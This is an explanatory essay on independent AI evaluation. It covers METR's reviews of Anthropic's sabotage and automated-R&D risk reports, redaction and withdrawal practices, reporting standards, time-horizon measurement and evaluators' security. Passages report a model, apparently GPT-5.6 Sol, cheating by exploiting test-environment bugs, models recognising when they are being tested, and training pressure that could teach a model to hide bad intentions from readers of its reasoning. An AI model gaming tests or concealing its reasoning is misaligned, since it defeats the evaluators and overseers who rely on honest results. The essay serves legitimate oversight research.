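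METR admits that it offered the exit partly to protect its working relationships, and that it showed restraint over redactions and unflattering claims partly for the same reason. Very few organisations would volunteer this. Readers now know to treat the report with caution, but they can't tell how much caution it needs without seeing the claims that METR left out. In METR's defence, the process had no template, and some companies might have refused to join without an easy way out. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what assessors and the public should see.

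### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times in just over a year. Because the terms changed but the developer did not, the reviews are unusually easy to compare.

| Published | Subject | Non-public material METR saw | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, an internal review, written and verbal answers | Review before publication, informally understood to cover confidential material only | No changes |
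| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor issue |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | A supplement with survey questions and monitoring results, plus material from the March review | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, August report | The internal risk report only | Redaction of any part and a veto | No redactions, minor edits |
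| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information | METR described every redaction important to its conclusions |

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, but let METR publish it even though it criticised Anthropic. In it, METR said it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. METR accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the fact that nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research after months of public use. Still, the parties described the veto as part of a pilot, and METR said in both March and May that it aimed to limit Anthropic's control to redactions.

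Criticism can also go unpublished because the developer resolves it before the review is released. An earlier version of METR's October 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had revised its report in response to many of METR's points. A review should lead to such revisions, but the public never saw the first list and couldn't judge how good Anthropic's reasoning had been without METR's help.

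In March and May 2026, METR published two versions of its review each time, one of the report as first received and one that took account of revisions. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, the revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR advised readers to refer to the earlier review. Other evaluators could publish both versions with little extra effort, which would credit the developer for making corrections and keep a record of what needed correcting.

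Going by the table, Anthropic's formal power over METR's text shrank, but redaction did the most damage to public understanding in November 2026. METR published its review alongside its much larger assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, which drew on about 11 weeks of access. The estimate that the pace had doubled came with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, and that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers who expect a shortage of computing power to slow things down therefore can't check whether METR considered this properly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating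 AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some internal disagreements, which is another reason to want the evidence.

The most likely explanation is that METR had seen more. An evaluator who reads only a finished risk report learns little confidential information, whereas one who spends 11 weeks with internal data may need such information to make its best arguments. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to measure independence, since a report with none may come from an evaluator who saw very little.

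The November redactions also show how hard it can be to tell whether a company is protecting trade secrets or avoiding embarrassment. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Evidence about the causes of the speed-up is valuable to competitors. It also bears on whether Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares on the stock market, already owed the public those measures. Anthropic did let METR publish the unwelcome view that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, which suggests that it wasn't mainly trying to avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can't confirm that from the redacted text.

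The terms for METR's six embedded employees are narrower, at least on paper. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly question redactions without revealing the redacted content. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the permitted redactions. An explanation of what is speeding up research doesn't obviously fall into any of these categories. The November assessment began before this arrangement and was separate from it, so the embedded team's first report will better test whether the narrower terms allow more evidence to be published.

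### What a reviewer of the full text can vouch for

A reviewer who has read both the full and redacted versions of a developer's report can tell the public several things it could not find out alone. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by four criteria: how extensive they were, whether the stated reasons were good, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they were material to METR's disagreements with the report. METR used the same criteria again in March 2026.

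For example, METR could confirm that the public version of the 2025 report marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers knew that nothing had been removed elsewhere. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) checked the reasons Anthropic gave for five redactions. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property, but one of these contained no intellectual property, although METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate. METR considered all five redactions defensible, but thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. These corrections are small, and they are useful mainly because a developer has less reason to overstate its reasons for redacting if it knows someone will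 check them.

A reviewer can also compare the public summary with the private evidence. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff and said that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Five had at first given answers that suggested it did, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learnt from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also saw the questionnaire, on which the lowest option was a probability below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the risk could still have been substantial.

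In the August 2026 report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate but made the speedup sound well below two, which only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out.

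There is a good deal that an external reviewer can't vouch for. In 2025 METR could not directly verify Anthropic's figures for effective compute (an estimate of how much computing power a model would have needed if algorithms had stayed the same). It wanted to interview employees to see whether their accounts matched the company's written answers, but had completed only one interview by publication. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies, which is reassuring but limited evidence.

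The same review shows why follow-up questions matter. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, because a model under such pressure might learn to hide bad intentions from anyone who reads its reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign of bad faith. A company can be wrong about its own model, and a reviewer who checks only that the public report matches the company's private beliefs will repeat the mistake.

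A reviewer also cannot vouch for documents it never saw. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Readers should give more weight to a review when the reviewers disclose their access this plainly, and should check that disclosure before the conclusion.

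### When an unfavourable assessment disappears

A reviewer's statement about redactions is useful only if the review is published. Suppose evaluators complete 100 assessments, 30 of them unfavourable, and developers silently withdraw from half of the unfavourable ones and none of the others. The public then sees 85 assessments, of which 15 (about 18%) are unfavourable, compared with 30% of all those completed.

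More generally, if a share *u* of assessments is unfavourable and developers withdraw a share *w* of those, the unfavourable share of what remains is *u*(1 − *w*) / (1 − *uw*). With *u* at 30%, this gives:

| Unfavourable assessments withdrawn | Assessments published | Unfavourable among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30% |
| Half | 85 | 18% |
| 80% | 76 | 8% |
| All | 70 | 0% |

The distortion in the example comes from the developers' right to withdraw after seeing the result, because they are more likely to use it when the result is bad. It can occur even if every published report is completely honest. Withdrawals would not distort the picture if they were equally common for good and bad results. If developers also withdrew half of the favourable assessments, the public would see 15 unfavourable reports out of 50, which is 30% again.

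These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. With so few leading developers, a percentage may not be the best way to think about the harm. If one company in a pilot of five has by far the worst monitoring and withdraws, the report may describe the other four accurately but omit the most dangerous case.

### Making withdrawal visible

The simplest remedy is to announce each engagement when it begins. In the example, readers would know that 100 assessments had started and that 15 had never appeared. They could work out that between 15% and 30% of the total were unfavourable, depending on the results of the missing ones. This range is wide, but it is much better than taking 18% at face value. A company would also have to consider how the disappearance of its assessment would look.

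The March and May 2026 reviews are a small precedent. Anthropic could veto publication, but it allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If Anthropic had blocked either review, METR could still have disclosed that it had started, and the missing publication would have been conspicuous.

Announcing an evaluation is harder when the model is unreleased, because the announcement could alert rivals to the launch. The evaluator could announce the engagement late, say 90 days after it starts, or an outside body could keep a sealed register and publish it on a fixed date. Either would keep the launch secret for long enough. Readers who notice that a report is missing also won't know why. The developer may have cancelled the model, or the evaluator may have run short of staff. The evaluator would therefore need the right to state who ended the engagement and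 at what stage, even if it could say nothing about the findings.

An earlier withdrawal deadline would also help. In METR's pilot, companies could apparently still leave after receiving their private reports. If the deadline had passed before METR shared any findings, a company could still have left because it found the work burdensome or distrusted the process, but it would have had to decide without knowing the results. Developers know their own models well and would sometimes guess the results correctly, so an earlier deadline would reduce the selection effect without removing it. Some companies would probably refuse to take part on these terms. METR may have been right to accept a worse rule in a first pilot in exchange for four participants, but that argument gets weaker each time a company repeats the exercise.

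A developer that expects a bad report can simply not sign up, and neither an announcement nor an early deadline prevents this. Regular assessments with a published list of invited companies would expose at least some of these refusals. METR designed its pilot to be repeated periodically and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. If Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI were missing from the next report, readers would notice and could ask the company why.

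## Reporting results honestly

An evaluator with full control over its text can still mislead readers by leaving out a setting that changed the score, or by leading with the most dramatic of several defensible numbers. Three documents set out what a good report contains. The government department ISED gives the view of its Canadian AI Safety Institute in *What information should AI evaluators share?* *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), offers a checklist for developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, advises outside evaluators on running automated tests.

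### What a report should contain

Taken together, and with SecureBio's own rules on disclosing access, they ask for roughly this:

| What the evaluator should state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The question, and the users or situation it concerns | A test of ordinary use says little about a determined attacker |
| Exact model version, settings, and which safeguards were on | A model that refuses to answer may still know the answer |
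| Access, and the time available for testing and interpretation | A short or restricted test can miss what a model can do |
| Number and type of tasks, and how they were graded | An AI grader can make the same mistake hundreds of times |
| Number of runs and the uncertainty in the result | A small difference between models may be chance |
| Human performance on the same tasks, or another comparison | A score of 40% could be poor or better than most experts |
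| The conclusion, what would have refuted it, and any notable disagreements | Readers can check whether the evidence supports the judgement |
| Limits and conflicts of interest | Readers can decide how far to generalise, and how much to trust |

ISED gives a good example of why uncertainty matters. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly has an interval of about 79% to 92%. The intervals overlap so much that the test gives little reason to prefer the second model.

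Evaluators usually adjust their prompts to get a model's best performance. If they do this on the same questions they use for the reported score, that score will partly reflect luck, and readers won't be able to tell from the score alone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests exploring with a handful of questions, tuning on 70–80% of the full set, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the final set while tuning.

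Perhaps the most valuable items in STREAM (McCaslin et al.) concern interpretation. STREAM asks reports to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether the evaluator fixed those conditions in advance. An evaluator who has already seen a score can nearly always find a reason to dismiss a high one or worry about a low one.

A report should also warn readers if the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the setting looked fake. The network asks evaluators to report any case where a model's output mentions that it is being tested, and adds that a model may have noticed even if its output doesn't mention it.

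The standards have large gaps. STREAM grades the quality of reporting, so a clear account of a bad test could score well. The network's document does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of AI agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them. METR does most of its work on agents, so it still has to rely heavily on its own judgement.

Ordinary practice also falls well short of the standards. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside party had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developer none. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more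 than 5% in about half of the cases. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether such a gap comes from a different prompt, a different version of the model or a mistake. Most of these results are ordinary benchmark scores. Risk assessments may be better documented, but companies cite benchmark scores in them too.

### Choosing a headline

Many people will read only a one-sentence summary of a result, so even an organisation that publishes a complete report has to decide what that sentence should say. METR has described how it made this decision for a trial whose results surprised its own staff.

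For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers with an average of five years' experience on their open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, recorded their screens and reported the time they spent.

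In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Economics experts had predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and that six did not, and mixed, unclear or no evidence on the other ten. They wrote that the result did not imply that AI tools were useless in other settings or that later models would fail to speed up the same developers.

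METR considered two headlines for the main chart, "Developers Overestimate Speedup" and "AI Slows Down Developers". The evidence for the first was stronger, because the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero but was far from the developers' guesses. METR also thought the overestimation was more likely to hold in other settings, and suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for future models.

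METR chose "slows down" anyway. It was confident that it had measured a real effect in this group, and felt that a headline about overestimation alone would understate it. The result was also in some tension with METR's earlier work, which had found that AI could complete increasingly long tasks. METR reasoned that if it was overestimating AI in general, playing down the slowdown would lead other people to overestimate AI too.

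This was probably the right decision, because an evaluator that softens a measured result to fit its expectations mostly tells readers what it already believed. METR then put as much context as it could into the chart's title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size of the projects, and the number of people and tasks. It had learnt to do this from its paper on time horizons, which many readers took to be about all tasks, although it covered only software tasks that a computer can score.

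Later work on newer tools gave a different but much less reliable answer. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. Those ten now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The tasks where AI helps most were probably missing, so METR thought the true speedup was likely larger, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup.

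People misread METR's update in opposite directions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that the original group's estimate was essentially unchanged, although it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, describes posts that presented the 18% as a proven speedup. METR had explained the problems near the top of its announcement, so careful wording has limited influence on what people repeat.

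### When the scoring rule decides the answer

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on whether METR counted cheating as failure, discarded it or counted it as success. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

To see why the numbers are so far apart, it helps to know how METR calculates a horizon. As METR (2026) explains, it fits a curve for each model that can be written as

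*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled human time *t*. The parameter *h* is the 50% time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its horizon depends on the few long tasks that it might fail. If it cheats on those, the scoring rule largely determines where the curve crosses 50%.

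None of the three treatments solves this:

- Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved by permitted means. But a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, and any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.
- Discarding the attempts avoids guessing what the model could have done, but it left METR with no data at all for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.
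- Counting cheating as success treats breaking the test as a way of passing it. That may say something about a model's ability to get around obstacles, but it no longer measures the software work the tasks were meant to represent. The estimate is also far outside the suite's range, because no task is longer than 30 hours.

According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The 11.3-hour estimate is below that threshold and follows METR's standard method, but METR did not consider it robust either, because it depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

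The network's *Best Practice* offers advice on preventing and detecting cheating, such as cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and using AI to scan the records of each run. Evaluators should also decide before the test how to score any cheating they find, then show how much the result changes under other scoring rules, which is roughly what METR did. If the results differ as much as they did for Sol, evaluators should report that the test didn't work on that model.

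METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its well-known chart, states that METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and it can stand behind the number. Sol's estimate seems not to have met that condition. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the last logged update to METR's data as of 6 October 2026 was from 8 May, before the Sol evaluation.

The choice of success rate also matters. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures Metavert took from METR's data give a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, both from the same curve. The 12-hour figure makes a better headline, but someone who wants to hand work to an agent without checking it would care more about the 70-minute one. METR's page charts both.

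### Correcting the record

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted these curves. The procedure had penalised large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. The mistake had also generally made 80% horizons too short.

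METR added a line to the chart's public log on the same day and published a full explanation on 20 March, which compared the old and new values for every model. METR (2026) also listed the correction in a progress report, next to its new research. The log entry is the weak point because it mentions a mistake that "affected our measurements" without giving its size or direction. Someone who had quoted an old figure would have to find the full explanation to learn whether the error mattered. A log entry could easily include the old and new values.

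METR's explanation went well beyond the mistake and included findings that an evaluator who only wanted to close the matter would have had no reason to publish. METR tested other reasonable ways to analyse the same data and found that the results for the strongest models were fragile. In one check, its statistician altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This only turned failures into passes, yet the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to bend to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks.

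SecureBio promises to publish errata to its reports if it discovers errors or changes its opinion. Including changes of opinion is unusual and useful, because a risk assessment with no factual errors can still become misleading, for example if its authors later decide that a safeguard they relied on is weaker than they had thought. Companies may keep citing the old conclusion unless the evaluator publicly withdraws it. SecureBio also promises a dated log of changes to its own practices, so outsiders can see if it relaxes a rule.

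An evaluator can easily publish corrections only if people don't punish it for them. The UKRIO code helps by distinguishing honest error from misconduct. Readers who treat every erratum as a sign of incompetence will end up trusting the organisations that never publish corrections.

### Do worried evaluators favour alarming results?

Earlier sections dealt mostly with pressure to make models look safe. But many people who work in AI evaluation entered the field because they fear what advanced AI could do, and METR says that many of its researchers worry that humanity is unprepared. Even if they are honest, they might check a reassuring result more carefully than a frightening one.

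Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a version of this charge about time horizons. It argues that METR measured human performance on a very small and biased sample of its peers, and that experts can accept flawed research if it gives "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative". Some of METR's figures support the criticism of the sample. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. METR concluded in a March analysis that its time estimates for most of the longest tasks were probably too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models.

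That analysis provides the most direct evidence on bias. Most of the reasonable alternatives it covers would lower recent 50% horizons. Other curve shapes reduced them by up to 35%, and leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the figure for Opus 4.6 by 40%. So METR's method, like its fitting mistake, made the headline numbers more alarming. However, the alternatives often raised the 80% horizons, and their results generally stayed within METR's very wide confidence intervals. This looks more like a method becoming unreliable near the limit of what it can measure than a consistent bias towards alarming results, though the 50% figures are the ones people quote.

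METR has also published a good deal that points the other way, most clearly the developer trial. In March 2026 it found that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. In its report on Sol, METR described OpenAI's detection of the model's misbehaviour as reassuring.

METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including its own staff, how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, and METR's employees gave the lowest answers of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that these employees knew about the earlier trial and had corrected for people's tendency to overestimate. They may have overcorrected. METR then examined seven respondents who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could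 see the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doesn't describe a similar check of the lowest answers, so in this case its extra scrutiny went against the alarming claims.

These examples make a crude bias less likely, but METR chose what to study and what to publish. Its rule of publishing estimates that it "can stand behind" allows a subtler bias, because people find it easier to stand behind a number they expected. The choice of topic may matter more, because an evaluator that tests only for dangers can report every result fairly and still give the public a gloomy picture.

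Evaluators should report their best estimate and its uncertainty, and leave the burden of proof to whoever makes the decision. Some people would accept a degree of bias towards caution. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by a critic who is sceptical of AI doom, argues that people who claim a system is safe should need airtight proof, while their opponents need only establish reasonable doubt. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to release a dangerous model, but a bad one for reporting a measurement. If an evaluator raises its estimate to be safe and a regulator then adds its own margin, they have counted the same caution twice, and nobody can tell how large the margin is.

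The main safeguards against bias work whichever direction the bias runs. Preregistration means agreeing on the method and objectives before collecting data. In the network's definition, the evaluator also drafts and reviews the report of results before it starts work on the model. This makes it harder to choose a scoring rule because it gives the preferred answer. Reporting the result under several scoring rules has a similar effect, and can handle surprises that a preregistered plan would miss. Publishing the data lets critics look for what the evaluator overlooked, and recording disagreements shows readers that someone qualified saw the evidence differently.

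Evidence that these safeguards work in AI evaluation is thin. Open data has the best record so far. *How to game the METR plot* used METR's published task information to point out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range in which most of 2025's progress took place. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* used data METR had released from its second developer experiment and found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the context. Neither analysis required permission from METR or a developer. But open data only helps when an evaluator can release the material, and much of the evidence from inside companies can't be released.

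The case for preregistration and checklists rests mainly on their use in other fields. McCaslin and colleagues point to reporting standards in medicine and preregistration in the social sciences, but they have not shown that STREAM makes conclusions about AI more accurate. Evaluators also may not fill in long forms voluntarily. Reuel and colleagues note that people have not widely adopted this kind of documentation in the past, and they designed their own system to collect most of its information automatically.

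Independent rechecking has stronger support because the Gujarat experiment included it. However, the auditors there were biased towards their clients, and nobody tested the rechecks separately. METR already has several people review each run that its software flags as possible cheating. It could also give a sample of runs to outside reviewers without telling them which model produced each run or how their decision would change the model's score, so that they couldn't favour an alarming or a reassuring result. Their rate of disagreement with METR would be worth publishing next to the confidence interval.

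## Protecting the information developers entrust to evaluators

Every outside reviewer who rechecks an evaluation run is one more person who could leak it. This hardly matters for a public model, but a developer that expects leaks will share less about an unreleased one.

### Who might attack an evaluator, and for what

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the threats. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies and evaluators. The report argues that better protection should make wider access possible, even though Google supported the project and a developer might like a report that makes outside access look dangerous.

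Thieves mostly want to use models they haven't paid for or couldn't otherwise get. An evaluator is a tempting target because it is much smaller than the developer but has access to the developer's models. Thieves took a similar indirect route in August 2025, when they stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. They used the tokens to copy large amounts of customer data.

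Rivals want secrets that would help them catch up, such as how a developer trains its models. They can also use a model's answers to build their own models, a technique called distillation. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this by querying OpenAI's models on a large scale. A stolen evaluator account would suit distillation well, because evaluators routinely send large numbers of queries.

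Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored groups as a threat in every category of risk except accidental exposure. States may want the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Evaluators rarely hold the weights of closed models, so a state that broke into an evaluator's systems would more likely get inside information or temporary use of a model. That could still make an evaluator worth attacking. In early 2026, METR had non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time.

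Insiders can steal information they already have permission to see. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the computing systems on which Google trains its AI. An evaluator's employee could also pass on secrets unintentionally, if what they know about one company's methods shapes their review of another company.

Information can leak without anyone attacking the evaluator. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers without adequate limits on what they could do with the files. The full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

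Few of these cases involved evaluators, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are still hypothetical. METR's two security incidents in 2026 are therefore unusually good evidence about security risks to evaluators.

### How the risk changes as access deepens

A developer can limit what a thief could steal from an evaluator by limiting what it shares with the evaluator. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels, each with its own risks.

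- **Black-box access.** The evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. It may also see the raw chain of thought, or use a "helpful-only" version that has had no training to refuse harmful requests. A malicious evaluator, or a thief with its key, could ask that version for help with a cyberattack.
- **Grey-box access.** The evaluator can also fine-tune the model or see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model thought each possible next token was. Someone with enough log-probabilities can work out parts of the model's architecture, such as its size. Fine-tuning also leaves the evaluator with hazardous material of its own, such as datasets that remove a model's safeguards.
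- **White-box access.** The evaluator can inspect and change the model's internal calculations. This gives the most accurate results, but it could let someone reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this. A developer can offer many grey-box and white-box tools through an API, so the weights never leave its servers, or invite the evaluator to work on site. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so their view is mostly a prediction.

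Information about a model can be treated separately from access to it. A developer might tell an evaluator only which safeguards it uses, or it might also share the exact thresholds of its filters and the prompts it uses to attack them. Those details would allow a much better test of the safeguards, but they would also be very helpful to an attacker. A developer that worries mainly about its written secrets could give an evaluator deeper access to the model and fewer documents. Documents cannot always replace access, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find without white-box access, however much the evaluator has read.

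Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of attack. The table gives some of their ratings.

| The evaluator can | Model theft | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Read its internals | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Change its internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
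| See training data | Not applicable | Low | High | Medium |
| See evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | High | Medium |

A "high" rating means that the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that it is likely. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They consider evaluation data one of the least risky things to share overall, but still rate it high for accidental exposure. Evaluators can hardly avoid holding this data because they produce the results.

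The two papers seem to disagree about fine-tuning. Hurel and colleagues rank the power to change a model as the riskiest kind of access, while Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning at the middle level and think that level is unlikely to pose significant security risks. The difference probably depends on whether the evaluator changes the copy that the public uses. Hurel and colleagues worry about an attacker who plants a lasting flaw that affects every later user. If the evaluator can fine-tune only a separate copy on the developer's servers, the public never uses the altered model, so Charnock and colleagues' view seems right.

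Hurel and colleagues also recommend protections, including keys that expire automatically, a duty to report breaches and a security assessment of the evaluator before it gets access. Their list doesn't cover tampering with the model, although they treat the access that allows it as the most dangerous. It also makes the developer responsible for nearly all the technical protections, even though transcripts and keys are often stored on the evaluator's computers, where the developer can do little to protect them.

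### How METR keeps secrets

METR has described its precautions as of February 2026 in unusual detail. Many are meant to stop leaks in ordinary conversation.

METR's six levels of confidentiality cover its access to models, relationships with developers, policy work and funding. Each Slack channel and document has its level as a prefix, so staff don't have to remember how secret it is. Nobody can share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing. METR's methods and tasks are open to most of its staff, and it eventually publishes much of this work.

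When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call its developer the "playful-panda lab". If staff used codenames only when they thought a stranger might be listening, a single misjudgment could reveal confidential information.

METR also silos sensitive work, so that only the researchers on a particular evaluation can query the model or read its outputs. They work on a secret copy of METR's agent and analysis code, which the rest of the staff can't open. An attacker who took over the account of someone outside the project would not get the model's outputs. However, the restrictions also mean that fewer colleagues can check the work.

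New staff get one-to-one training in which a colleague plays someone asking awkward questions. METR gives them standard replies and a list of easy mistakes:

- Putting a secret in the title of a calendar event, which may appear on the screen outside a meeting room.
- Confirming that METR does not have access to a model. If staff deny testing one company's model and decline to comment on another's, the listener learns something about the second.
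- Betting on a public prediction market about a subject on which METR may have inside knowledge.
- Discussing secrets in a room with poor soundproofing.

Staff may criticise a developer on the basis of public information, for example by pointing out that its safety policy lacks something METR recommends. They should avoid saying that no company has a model that can do a certain task, because listeners could take this as a hint about unreleased models.

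METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong each time. It praises staff for handling secrets carefully and encourages them to report possible lapses in a dedicated channel. An evaluator that mainly punished mistakes would probably hear about fewer of them.

The technical controls deal more with outsiders, although several also limit what a dishonest employee could do.

| Control at METR | What it helps prevent |
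|---|---|
| Login by FIDO2 only, which uses a security key or similar device that works only with the genuine site | A thief logging in with a password stolen through a fake login page |
| Most services accept only approved devices | A thief with valid login details getting in from another computer |
| Models sit behind a private network, and a proxy checks permission for every request | Outsiders reaching the models from the internet, and staff using models outside their project |
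| Researchers see transcripts only from models they may access | A curious or dishonest colleague reading another project's results |
| METR manages its computers centrally and updates them automatically | Attackers using known flaws in old software |
| Computers run only approved programs and browser extensions | Malicious software reading what staff can read |
| Certain sensitive documents open only on authorised devices | A thief reading a copied file elsewhere |
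| A central system collects logs, and alerts escalate if nobody resolves them within 12 hours | An intrusion continuing unnoticed |
| METR reviews access periodically and runs security tests and audits at least once a year | Old permissions staying active, and flaws staying hidden |

METR runs background checks before hiring people. It also puts extra protection on its administrator accounts, because an attacker who took over one could switch off many of the other security controls.

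Apollo Research publishes a shorter list of security controls than METR. It keeps sensitive information to as few people as is practical and ties each person's access to their role. It also mentions strong authentication, physical security, logging, and protection for email and devices. The two lists overlap a good deal, but Apollo gives few specifics. "Strong authentication" might mean a security key or a code sent by text message, which is much easier to steal. Apollo offers details to partners who have concerns, so developers may know a lot more than the public.

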